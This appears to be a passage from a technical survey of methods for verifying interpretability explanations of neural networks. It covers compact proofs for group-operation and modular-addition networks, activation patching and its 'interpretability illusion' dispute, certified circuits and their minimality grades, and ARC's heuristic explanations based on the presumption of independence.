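Chughtai and colleagues had explained such networks in 2023 using representations, which assign each rearrangement a matrix so that carrying out two rearrangements in turn corresponds to multiplying their matrices. On their account, the network converts both inputs to matrices, multiplies them and compares the product with each possible answer. In 2024, Stander and colleagues instead proposed an explanation using cosets, which are blocks of related rearrangements, such as all those that move the first object to the third place. On this account, a neuron stays near zero when the correct answer belongs to a certain block, and otherwise raises the scores of the answers outside that block.

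Wu and colleagues found that in all the networks they examined, each neuron's weights came from a single representation and were roughly constant on cosets. But neither the representation explanation nor the coset explanation fully determined what the network computes. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the ReLU step as a black box. The coset explanation allowed many choices of weights, some of which would give a poor network, and it omitted the bias $w_b$.

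The new explanation concerns how the neurons fit together. The simplest circuit for $S_5$ uses five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each rearrangement $g$ has a matrix $\rho(g)$ that permutes these vectors just as $g$ permutes the objects. For every ordered pair of vectors $b$ and $b'$, the network has a neuron (or several that add up to one), which makes 25 in all. When one adds up their contributions, the circuit's score for $z$ is

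$$-\sum_{b,b'}b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^{\top}(b-b')\big],$$

where $a$ is a vector that all the neurons share. The inputs and the answer now appear only in the combination $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the rearrangement that moves nothing exactly when $z$ is the right answer. A network that followed this formula perfectly would therefore give the right answer the same lead over its rivals on all 14,400 inputs, and running it once would be enough to measure that lead.

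### The verifier step by step

The verifier makes use of this in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It computes the idealised network's margin, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one.
3. For each input, it calculates from the weights an upper limit on how much of that lead the real network could lose by deviating from the idealised one.
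4. It counts the inputs on which the margin is larger than this limit. On those the real network must be right, so their share is a lower bound on its accuracy.

A group with two elements, $+1$ and $-1$ under multiplication, is small enough to do by hand. Wu and colleagues give an exact circuit for it, which their $S_5$ networks use to keep track of whether a rearrangement is odd or even:

$$\tilde f(z\mid x,y)=z-z\,\mathrm{ReLU}[x-y]-z\,\mathrm{ReLU}[y-x].$$

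If $x=y$, both neurons are zero and the score is $z$, so the answer $+1$ scores 1 and the answer $-1$ scores $-1$. If $x\neq y$, one neuron equals 2 and the score is $-z$, so $-1$ scores 2 more than $+1$. The margin is therefore 2 on every input.

Suppose a trained network matches this circuit except in how it responds to $x$. The first neuron should receive $+1$ when $x=+1$ and $-1$ when $x=-1$, but it receives $1.2$ and $-1.6$. The second should receive $-1$ and $+1$, but it receives $-0.7$ and $1.7$. For $x=+1$, the errors are 0.2 and 0.3. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so each score is off by at most $0.2+0.3=0.5$, and the right answer's lead shrinks by at most 1.0. For $x=-1$, the errors are 0.6 and 0.7, so the lead shrinks by at most 2.6.

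| $x,\;y$ | Right answer | Margin | Largest possible loss | Certified? | Actual lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1,+1$ | $+1$ | 2 | 1.0 | yes | 1.0 |
| $+1,-1$ | $-1$ | 2 | 1.0 | yes | 2.4 |
| $-1,+1$ | $-1$ | 2 | 2.6 | no | 3.4 |
| $-1,-1$ | $+1$ | 2 | 2.6 | no | 0.6 |

The verifier certifies 50%, although the network is right on all four inputs. It ignores $y$ to save time, so it does not account for two facts that make the errors harmless. In the third row the errors favor the right answer, and in the fourth row the first neuron is switched off, so its error has no effect. If the explanation had described a circuit that always gives the wrong answer, the margin would have been $-2$ and the bound 0%, which is still valid.

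### Results for the group networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Their verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It certified an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and 0% for roughly half.

They then examined the failures and found that 45 networks visibly did not fit the explanation. In some, the vector $a$ differed between neurons, and in others, some of the pairs of vectors were missing. The average bound for the remaining 55 was 91.7%, so about ten networks that seemed to fit the explanation still got a bound below 95%. The explanation did worse on the alternating group $A_5$, where 78% of the networks did not fit it.

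The threefold saving does not count the work of finding the explanation for each network. A program labels every neuron and groups the vectors into clusters. Because the clustering is unreliable, Wu and colleagues ran it several times and kept whichever string gave the best bound. This is harmless because the method is sound, so no string can produce a false bound. But someone who only wanted to know the accuracy of one of these networks would do better to run it on all 14,400 inputs.

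Neither earlier explanation yielded a non-vacuous bound. Wu and colleagues wrote a verifier for the coset explanation, and it returned a bound of 0% on every network. The verifier's idealised networks had a positive margin, but the upper limit on how far the trained networks could deviate from them was far larger than that margin.

This doesn't show that the coset explanation is false, because a verifier can also fail when the explanation leaves something out or when the verifier's inequalities are too crude, as in the two-element example. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the coset verifier's worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, and that there is no formal rule for turning an informal explanation into a bound. Their own explanation gave no meaningful result when they adapted the method to bound the networks' loss instead of their accuracy, even for networks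 whose accuracy they had certified.

Wu and colleagues settle part of the dispute by proving that, for the weights by which a single neuron reads one input, the structure they found is equivalent to the two earlier properties taken together. Both earlier papers had correctly described individual neurons but lacked a precise account of how the neurons combine. The new account may also explain why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn one four-dimensional representation of $S_5$ much more often than another of the same size. The more common one needs at least 5 vectors and so 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons, and these networks have only 128.

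Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation with interventions, such as swapping the weights for the two inputs or replacing ReLU with the absolute value. Wu and colleagues repeated these on networks trained to add modulo 53, where the coset algorithm is impossible because the group has no non-trivial proper subgroups. The effects went in the same direction. For instance, swapping the weights reduced accuracy to about 4% on these networks and to 1% on $S_5$. Failing the interventions could have counted against the coset explanation, but passing them was weak evidence for it. With compact proofs, by contrast, a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a poor bound is only weak evidence against it.

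### Bounding an MLP that computes an integral

The Max-of-K networks had no MLP layer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies the MLP layer in a network that adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58. Such networks learn to represent numbers by sines and cosines at a few frequencies. Earlier researchers knew what went into the MLP and what came out, but they had established how the output depended on the input only by trying every input.

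Yip and colleagues found that each neuron computes the area of a rectangle under a curve, and that the layer adds up the rectangles to approximate an integral. For a frequency $k$ and a possible answer $c$, the integral is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron stands for one value of the angle $\phi$. The formula is a derived result, and the claim that a trained MLP approximates it is a claim about particular weights.

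To bound the error, the proof splits ReLU into a linear part, which is easy to handle separately, and an absolute value. The absolute value's curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so a rectangle of width $w$ centred on its neuron's angle misses the true area by at most $w^2/2$. This slope limit is the same for all $a$, $b$ and $c$, so a single pass over the neurons bounds the error on every input. The formula requires each neuron's output angle to be exactly twice its input angle, so the bound includes a further term for neurons that deviate from this.

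For the four frequencies in Yip and colleagues' main network, the certified relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, where anything below 1 counts as non-vacuous. The actual error, measured by brute force, was between 0.03 and 0.05. The certified figures are more than ten times larger partly because the errors from rectangles that are too tall cancel those from neighboring rectangles that are too short, and they know no efficient way to account for this cancellation. The result bounds the error in only part of the MLP's output and doesn't certify that the network adds correctly.

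They trained 151 such networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. The integral was a good approximation for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks, with a median certified error of 0.40.

A bound on one part of a network can be non-vacuous even when the explanation of the whole network is incomplete. According to the integral, the main network's scores should shrink when $\cos(k(a-b)/2)$ is close to zero. A formula without this shrinkage fits the real scores better, accounting for 98% of the variation instead of 86%. This is because most neurons also have a smaller component at twice the main frequency, which compensates for the shrinkage. The bound did not cover this component.

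### Larger models

All of these proofs depend on someone studying a small network and designing a proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general procedure instead. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of features. If the features explain the model, one can follow them from layer to layer and bound how far the true activations stray from the reconstruction. Let $\varepsilon^{l}$ be the bound at layer $l$, $K^l$ the most by which that layer can magnify a difference, and $\tau^l$ the new error that the layer introduces. Then

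$$\varepsilon^{l}=K^l\varepsilon^{l-1}+\tau^l.$$

The factors $K^l$ multiply from layer to layer, which is the compounding problem again.

On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the bound was non-vacuous within an MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. The more useful result came from the part of the error $\tau^l$ that arises when several features act on the same neuron. The paper uses this part to measure how strongly features interact. Penalising it while training the crosscoder can concentrate each neuron's input on a single feature. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at every neuron, a crosscoder trained with the penalty retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for one trained without it.

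In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bound the largest gap between GPT-2's activations and a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, over a region of activations around a given sentence. The region is meant to cover versions of the sentence with synonyms substituted. The gap grows in later layers, and looser bounds don't fully explain this, since adversarial attacks also found larger errors there. Retraining the autoencoder with certification in mind reduced the bound in one layer by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to stay among the strongest throughout the region. These guarantees cover only the autoencoder's fidelity near particular inputs, whereas a compact proof bounds the model's accuracy over all inputs.

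### Compact proofs as a test of explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi have argued for compact proofs on philosophical grounds. In a companion to their paper on what counts as an explanation, they propose an Explanatory Virtues Framework, a list of the qualities that make one explanation better than another. They draw it from four views in the philosophy of science: the Bayesian view, Thomas Kuhn's, David Deutsch's, and the nomological view, on which good explanations appeal to general laws. They judge compact proofs promising because the method takes account of many of these qualities. (Jaburi is also one of the authors of the study of group operations.)

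Proving a bound is an attractive way to test an explanation because a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. The proof must also be sound, so any change that makes the explanation fit the weights less well tends to lower the bound. This makes the explanation hard to adjust after the fact, which matters to Deutsch. Most other tests measure only accuracy, which an explanation can always gain by adding more detail.

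But the score depends on choices that have little to do with the explanation. For the group networks, the accuracy bounds succeeded but the loss bounds failed, even though the explanation and weights were the same. A proof also requires someone to specify the correct output, which is simple for group operations but much harder for most of what a language model does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a clear definition of simplicity among the work still to do.

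The proof also doesn't establish that the explanation is right, which is what people want to conclude from it. The theorem is only that a certain network has at least a certain accuracy. The explanation helped to find the proof but doesn't appear in the statement, and brute force proves a stronger statement without any explanation. To conclude that the explanation is right, one has to argue that a wrong one would have been unlikely to give such a short and tight proof, which is plausible but heuristic. For the group networks, the verifier establishes more than accuracy, because it also bounds how far the scores deviate from those of an idealised network. But that idealised network can have more than one correct description, as the dispute over representations and cosets showed.

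A proof about finished weights also can't explain why training produced them. The 100 networks on $S_5$ were trained on the same data with the same settings but from different starting weights, and only 55 of them fit the explanation. Networks in which the vector $a$ varied between neurons tended to have a higher loss and larger weights. Wu and colleagues suggest that these networks settled in a poor local minimum by chance, which is a claim about the training process.

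## What interventions on circuits show, and what certificates add

The proofs that gave useful bounds on a whole network's accuracy were all for very small networks. Researchers who study larger networks rely mostly on patching. They infer an activation's role from the change in the output, and this inference can be wrong even when the change is measured exactly.

### From a hypothesis to a faithfulness score

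GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, continues the text "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to" with "Mary". In 2023 Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads, called name movers, use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for the activations that carry the position signal. Their experiments run like this:

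1. The hypothesis is that a certain component carries the position of the repeated name.
2. The researchers write pairs of texts that differ only in the order of the two names at the start. The right answer is the same in both.
3. They run the model on one text and store the component's activation.
4. They run it on the other text, putting the stored activation in place of the component's own.
5. They measure how far the answer moves. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now avoid the wrong position and lean towards "John".

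Let $D$ be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Without a patch it averages about 3.5, which makes "Mary" about 33 times as probable as "John". The effect of the patch is

$$1-\frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D}.$$

This measure is 0% if nothing changes, 100% if the model scores the two names equally, and above 100% if it scores "John" higher. Makelov and colleagues also count how often the answer flips to "John".

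To build a circuit from single components, researchers collect the components with large effects, patch everything else, and compare the resulting circuit with the whole model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines the circuit error as the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model give different outputs. One minus this error can serve as a faithfulness score, so a circuit that agrees with the model on 940 of 1,000 texts scores 94%. To agree with the model on a text where the model makes a mistake, the circuit has to make the same mistake.

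The score is an exact fact about those 1,000 texts. The claim that this is how the model picks the name requires more. Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind causal claims from patching:

- *Circuit completeness*: the chosen components account for every causal pathway.
- *Pathway exclusivity*: the patch does not activate a pathway that is normally dormant.
- *Metric sufficiency*: the measured quantity captures the behaviour in question.

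A circuit can easily be incomplete when components can compensate for one another, because a search that tests them one at a time may leave them all out. For example, Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 Small that act somewhat like the name mover heads on the indirect object identification task. A high faithfulness score doesn't rule out a missing pathway, because the circuit may reproduce the answer by one pathway while another, outside the circuit, does the same job in the intact model.

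### A patch that activates a dormant pathway

If features are directions, patching a whole component is too coarse. Subspace patching changes an activation only along a direction $v$ of length one. With $a$ for the activation in the present run and $a'$ for the stored one, the patched activation is

$$a+\big(v\cdot a'-v\cdot a\big)\,v.$$

Makelov and colleagues use a network with three hidden neurons to show how this can mislead. On input $x$ the neurons have the values $(x,0,x)$, and the output is the third value plus twice the second, which equals $x$. The first neuron has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is always 0. The third carries the input to the output.

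Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which excludes the third neuron, changes the activation from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. This patch has the same effect on the output as replacing the third neuron. It works because the disconnected neuron differs between the two runs, and patching along the sum of the disconnected and dormant neurons turns that difference into activity in the dormant one.

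Makelov and colleagues then found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the heads that write the position signal and the heads that read it, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to its activations, using gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, changes the answer as intended. The MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. For comparison, they also ran the search on the residual stream.

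| What they patched | Effect | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

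The MLP direction seems to carry the signal, yet patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when the part disconnected from later computation is removed. The residual stream direction passes both checks. But no part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so Makelov and colleagues had to define "disconnected" relative to three name mover heads. Validating this direction therefore depended on already knowing much of the circuit.

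A similar pattern appeared with facts. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, one-dimensional patches could make it complete a text about the Eiffel Tower with "Rome", and removing the disconnected part of the patch eliminated the effect. This may explain why small edits to a layer's weights can change a fact even when the fact doesn't seem to be stored there.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the Stanford group that developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. (This is a different Wu from the one who studied group operations.) They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore. A faithful representation may well include some of that variation, so a disconnected part is not evidence of a problem.

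To show that the test is unfair, they apply it to the third neuron of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the input. Its direction is $(0,0,1)$. Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$. By their calculation, patching along this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so a good direction loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

This calculation depends on how the remainder is scaled. The remainder has a length of about 0.45, while the patching formula requires a vector of length one. Wu, Geiger and colleagues mention that the original code rescales it. They expect this to make matters worse, but it lets the good direction pass, because the activation becomes $(1,\,1.6,\,1.8)$ and the output is 5. The illusory direction also passes, because its remainder points the same way. The test can separate good directions from bad ones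 in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions, but not in the toy network, where the single output depends on the hidden layer along only one direction.

They object to the metric used for the GPT-2 evidence. The model gets the name right 91.6% of the time, but the patch flips at most 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They routinely see much higher figures in their own work, such as 85% for a reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that consistently moves the scores halfway matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. An effect of 46.7% cuts the average lead from 3.5 to about 1.9, which leaves "Mary" well ahead. Both measurements are correct, but the two groups disagree about which one captures the behaviour.

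Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these results. Wu, Geiger and colleagues point out that the toy network can be seen as computing $x-x+x$, which copies the input in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between the two is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden layer swaps their roles. In GPT-2, however, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components. They also think it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains a pair of signals that always cancel. Their best evidence comes from a control experiment. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction to patch, and the effect was even stronger. Training can't have stored a variable in random weights, so the success of such a patch is poor evidence that training stored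 one in the real layer.

### Several explanations with perfect scores

Méloux and colleagues asked whether the field's criteria would single out one explanation even if every score were perfect. They trained networks on Boolean functions, which take and return only 0s and 1s, and kept the networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

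Some researchers look for a circuit first and then interpret it. Using this approach, Méloux and colleagues found many circuits with zero error and several valid interpretations of the same circuit. Other researchers start from an algorithm and search the network's activations for its variables. They measure the match by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches that change the network's output in the same way as the corresponding change to the algorithm would change the algorithm's output. With this approach, the same study found that several algorithms got a perfect score on the same network, and that a single algorithm got a perfect score at several locations in the network.

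A hand-made XOR network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Let

$$n_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad n_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad y=n_1-2n_2.$$

Two interpretations fit the activations on all four inputs. The natural one is that $n_1$ is above zero when at least one input is 1, $n_2$ detects when both are, and the output means "at least one but not both". The other is that the first neuron has already computed XOR, since $n_1$ equals 1 if and only if exactly one input is 1. On this reading, the values 0 and 2 both mean "no", and the output merely copies the first neuron's answer.

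Patching can decide between these two. If we take the value of $n_1$ from the input $(1,1)$, which is 2, and put it into a run on $(0,0)$, the output goes from 0 to 2. On the copying account it shouldn't change, because the neuron means "no" in both runs. Interventions can therefore show more than inspection, but they don't always decide between accounts. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, patching along either the third neuron or the illusory direction makes the output exactly equal to the other run's input, so the algorithm "copy the input" gets a perfect score in both places.

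Networks this small are enough to prove that the criteria don't guarantee a unique answer, but we can't use them to estimate how many alternatives a typical circuit in a language model has.

Sparse autoencoders face a related problem, because the features they find depend on how many the researcher allows. Lin and Liu describe a 2025 study in which Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and inserted features from a larger one into a smaller one. About a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one. Features of the larger one could also be broken down into combinations of the smaller one's features. A circuit described using such features may therefore change with the size of the autoencoder, even though the model stays the same. Lin and Liu go too far in concluding that if no canonical list exists, the decomposition is arbitrary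 up to rotation, since the features on a short list can be correct even if others are missing.

### How often papers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu examined ten papers on circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction (the matching of algorithms to activations) and probing. None had a section on its identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not discuss them. Five papers used a validation metric, such as faithfulness or the effect of an ablation, as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three more did so partly. The other two, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, separated the metric from the assumptions, and were mainly about how methods fail.

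These counts are not estimates for the field, because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately instead of at random. A single person also coded them. In a follow-up, two people coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. The two coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Either 19 or 26 papers substituted a metric for assumptions, depending on how the disagreements are resolved.

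Lin and Liu treat one result of the follow-up as solid, which is that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section. But you can't tell from an abstract whether the main text has such a section, so the result adds very little to the one for the first ten.

Lin and Liu also describe some papers inaccurately. They write that Makelov and colleagues assumed the patched subspace was the only cause of the effect, but Makelov and colleagues tested this by comparing the effect with and without the disconnected part. They also say that a 2023 study of sparse autoencoders by Bricken and colleagues used GPT-2, when it analysed a small one-layer transformer. Lin and Liu released their notes on each paper, so others can check the coding.

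The proposal doesn't depend on the counts. Under it, papers that make causal claims would say so in the abstract, number their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if that assumption failed. The test matters more than a dedicated heading for the assumptions. For the MLP direction in GPT-2, stating pathway exclusivity would have suggested patching the whole layer to see whether the effect survives, which is an easy test.

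### Replacing samples with regions

These scores also come from a finite set of inputs, a weakness that stating assumptions does not fix. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for circuits whose agreement with the model they can prove over a continuous region of inputs. For an image $x$, the region contains every image in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$.

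They define two properties. Write $f_G$ for the output of the whole network and $f_C$ for the output of the circuit. A circuit is *input-robust* if, with everything outside it fixed at a constant such as zero,

$$|f_C(z)-f_G(z)|\le\delta\quad\text{for every }z\text{ in the region.}$$

A circuit is *patching-robust* if, on the original image $x$, its output stays within $\delta$ of the model's output when the components outside the circuit are set to their values on any image $z$ in the region.

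To prove such statements, Hadad and colleagues use a verifier, a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the condition holds throughout the region. It may run out of time. Verifiers normally handle one network, but these properties compare two, so they join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same image $z$, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the model receives $z$ and the circuit receives $x$, and extra connections carry the activations of the excluded components from the model into the circuit.

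The search starts from the whole network, tries removing each component in turn, and keeps a removal only if the verifier can still prove the property. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search but checked agreement only on the given images. Each circuit covered a batch of three images.

| Task | Components | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled circuit: robust | Certified circuit: size | Time to certify |
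|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

These figures are averages. A filter is a small pattern detector that a network applies across an image. The digit network has only 10,479 parameters. (The paper sometimes says it has 31 neurons, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.) The certified circuits were robust in every case, as certification guarantees, and were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. The sampled search took less than a second.

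The comparison shows that testing a circuit on three images reveals little about how it behaves on nearby images. It doesn't show how a more careful sampling method would do, because the sampled search used no perturbed images. The certified regions are also tiny, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.01 for the digits. At 0.05, none of the sampled circuits was robust, and the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons.

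Certification also doesn't determine which metric to use. For the digits, the certificate allows the circuit's score for the right digit to differ from the model's by up to 2 and doesn't limit the other scores, so the circuit could predict a different digit. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the right digit to keep half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust, with an average of 5.2 neurons.

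The test of patching robustness compared certified circuits with circuits found by setting the excluded components to zero or to their average values. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by zeroing or averaging were robust, depending on the task and the method. These figures exclude cases in which the verifier ran out of time, which happened in 31% of cases for the photographs. The certified circuits for the photographs kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so they do little to narrow down which filters matter.

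The patching guarantee has a further weakness: the patches come from images almost identical to the original, so an excluded component keeps nearly its original value and the information about the image that it encodes. As the region shrinks to a point, every circuit passes, even an empty one. In a later experiment that required both kinds of robustness, the search once removed every component and still satisfied the condition, a case Hadad and colleagues excluded from their results. Wider regions make the test harder to pass. For the digits, the average patching-robust circuit grew from 11.3 neurons at $\varepsilon=0.005$ to 23.2 at 0.05.

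### Four grades of minimality

A circuit that contains the whole network is perfectly faithful and explains nothing, so researchers want small ones. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a network of six nodes. Writing $\oplus$ for XOR, the nodes are

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0.$$

The output is the XOR of all six nodes. Since $a\oplus a=0$, the equal pairs cancel, leaving $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful if the XOR of its nodes is $x_2$ on all four inputs. Of the 64 possible sets of nodes, 16 are faithful.

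| Grade | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example | Faithful circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some node breaks it | all six nodes | 16 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single node breaks it | $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of nodes breaks it | $\{v_2,v_4\}$ | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer nodes | $\{v_1\}$ | 1 |

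The set of all six nodes is only quasi-minimal, because $v_6$ is always 0 and can be removed. The paper's example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal is $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$, but removing any one of those five nodes breaks it, so it is also locally minimal. The set $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ is not subset-minimal, because $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel and can be removed together. Neither node of $\{v_2,v_4\}$ can be removed, because $x_1\oplus(x_1\oplus x_2)=x_2$ needs both.

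A search that removes one node at a time removes only $v_6$ here, whatever order it tries the nodes in, and then stops with five nodes when one would be enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that the same search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Faithfulness is not monotonic in the XOR network, where $\{v_1\}$ is faithful but $\{v_1,v_2\}$ is not.

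They also prove that requiring input and patching robustness together makes faithfulness monotonic, under two conditions. The patching region must contain the input region, and any activations that components can have separately must also be possible jointly. The second condition is demanding. It fails if two neurons both carry the same number $x$ between 0 and 1, because each can be 0 or 1 but no input makes one 0 and the other 1. Neurons in a trained network depend on the same pixels, so subset-minimality is guaranteed there only if the conditions are shown to hold.

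Finding the smallest circuit of all is harder. Hadad and colleagues put a lower bound on its size using groups of components whose removal breaks the network. Suppose that removing $a$ breaks it, and so does removing $b$ and $c$ together. If faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain $a$ and at least one of $b$ and $c$, so it has at least two components. With enough groups, the lower bound equals the size of the smallest circuit. On single digit images, using groups of up to three neurons, some circuits from the simple search met the bound.

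### Certified circuits that disagree

The five subset-minimal circuits of the XOR network each have a perfect certificate, since they match the network exactly on every possible input, but they describe different computations. The circuit $\{v_1\}$ passes $x_2$ straight to the output, while $\{v_2,v_4\}$ first mixes $x_2$ with $x_1$ and then undoes the mixing. Certificates remove sampling error, and these circuits have none, so testing more inputs or tightening the bounds could not favour one over another.

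Choosing the smallest circuit selects $\{v_1\}$, but this reflects a preference for short explanations, not a finding about the network. There may also be more than one smallest circuit. A network that takes the XOR of three copies of $x_2$ has three, one for each copy. In trained networks, as Hadad and colleagues note, the circuit the search returns depends on the order in which it tries components, and a certificate would be equally valid for each result.

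The same holds for patches. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, one line of algebra proves that patching along the illusory direction works for every pair of inputs, and an equally short proof shows the same for patching the third neuron.

Méloux and colleagues discuss responding to this by no longer seeking the one true explanation and requiring only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help to control it. Any of the five XOR circuits can be used to predict outputs, but they are less useful for control. Someone who trusted $\{v_1\}$ would expect $v_2$ to be irrelevant, but removing $v_2$ from the full network changes its output from $x_2$ to $x_1\oplus x_2$. Someone who trusted $\{v_2,v_4\}$ would expect $v_1$ to be irrelevant, but removing it makes the output 0 on every input.

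## Estimates that assume independence until structure is shown

Compact proofs and certified circuits hold for every input in their range, so they must allow for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with why the network works. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that this makes proof too strict a standard for large networks. Each incidental interaction adds an error term, which the proof must set to its worst-case value, and the final bound gets looser as these terms accumulate.

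A proof could rule out the worst case by showing that the interactions are unrelated, but it is hard to prove a lack of structure. Almost everyone believes that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, for example, but nobody has proved it. ARC's other examples include the Collatz conjecture and certain cryptographic hash functions, whose outputs look random, though nobody can prove why.

ARC's alternative is to assume no structure by default, make a best guess on that basis, and change the guess when somebody points structure out. For the fraction of π's digits that are zero, the guess is 1/10. ARC calls the reasoning behind such a guess a heuristic explanation. It is defeasible, meaning a new fact can overturn the conclusion even if every step was reasonable, so how much to trust it depends on how hard people have looked for structure.

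### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call the default the presumption of independence and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in much the same form. Two quantities count as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) has a small example, the formula

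$$(x_1\wedge x_2)\wedge(x_2\wedge x_3),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". Each bracket is true for a quarter of all inputs, so the presumption gives $\tfrac14\times\tfrac14=\tfrac1{16}$ for the whole. The right answer is $\tfrac18$, because both brackets use $x_2$. Once somebody points out the shared input, the estimate can be corrected without running the formula on anything.

Mathematicians often reason this way. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, mentions a 1971 argument by Erdős and Ulam for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. A simple argument of this kind treats $a^n+b^n$ as an arbitrary number of its size. Near $X^n$, successive $n$th powers are about $nX^{n-1}$ apart, so the chance of hitting one is about $1/(nX^{n-1})$. About $2X$ pairs have $X$ as their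 larger member, which makes the expected number of solutions roughly

$$\sum_X \frac{2X}{nX^{n-1}}=\frac2n\sum_X X^{2-n}.$$

For $n\ge4$ the sum is finite and comes mostly from small numbers, which anyone can check by hand. For $n=3$ it grows without limit, so the argument predicts infinitely many solutions, but Euler showed in the eighteenth century that there are none. The presumption of independence fails for cubes because one can use algebra to build new solutions from old ones, so there tend to be either very many or almost none.

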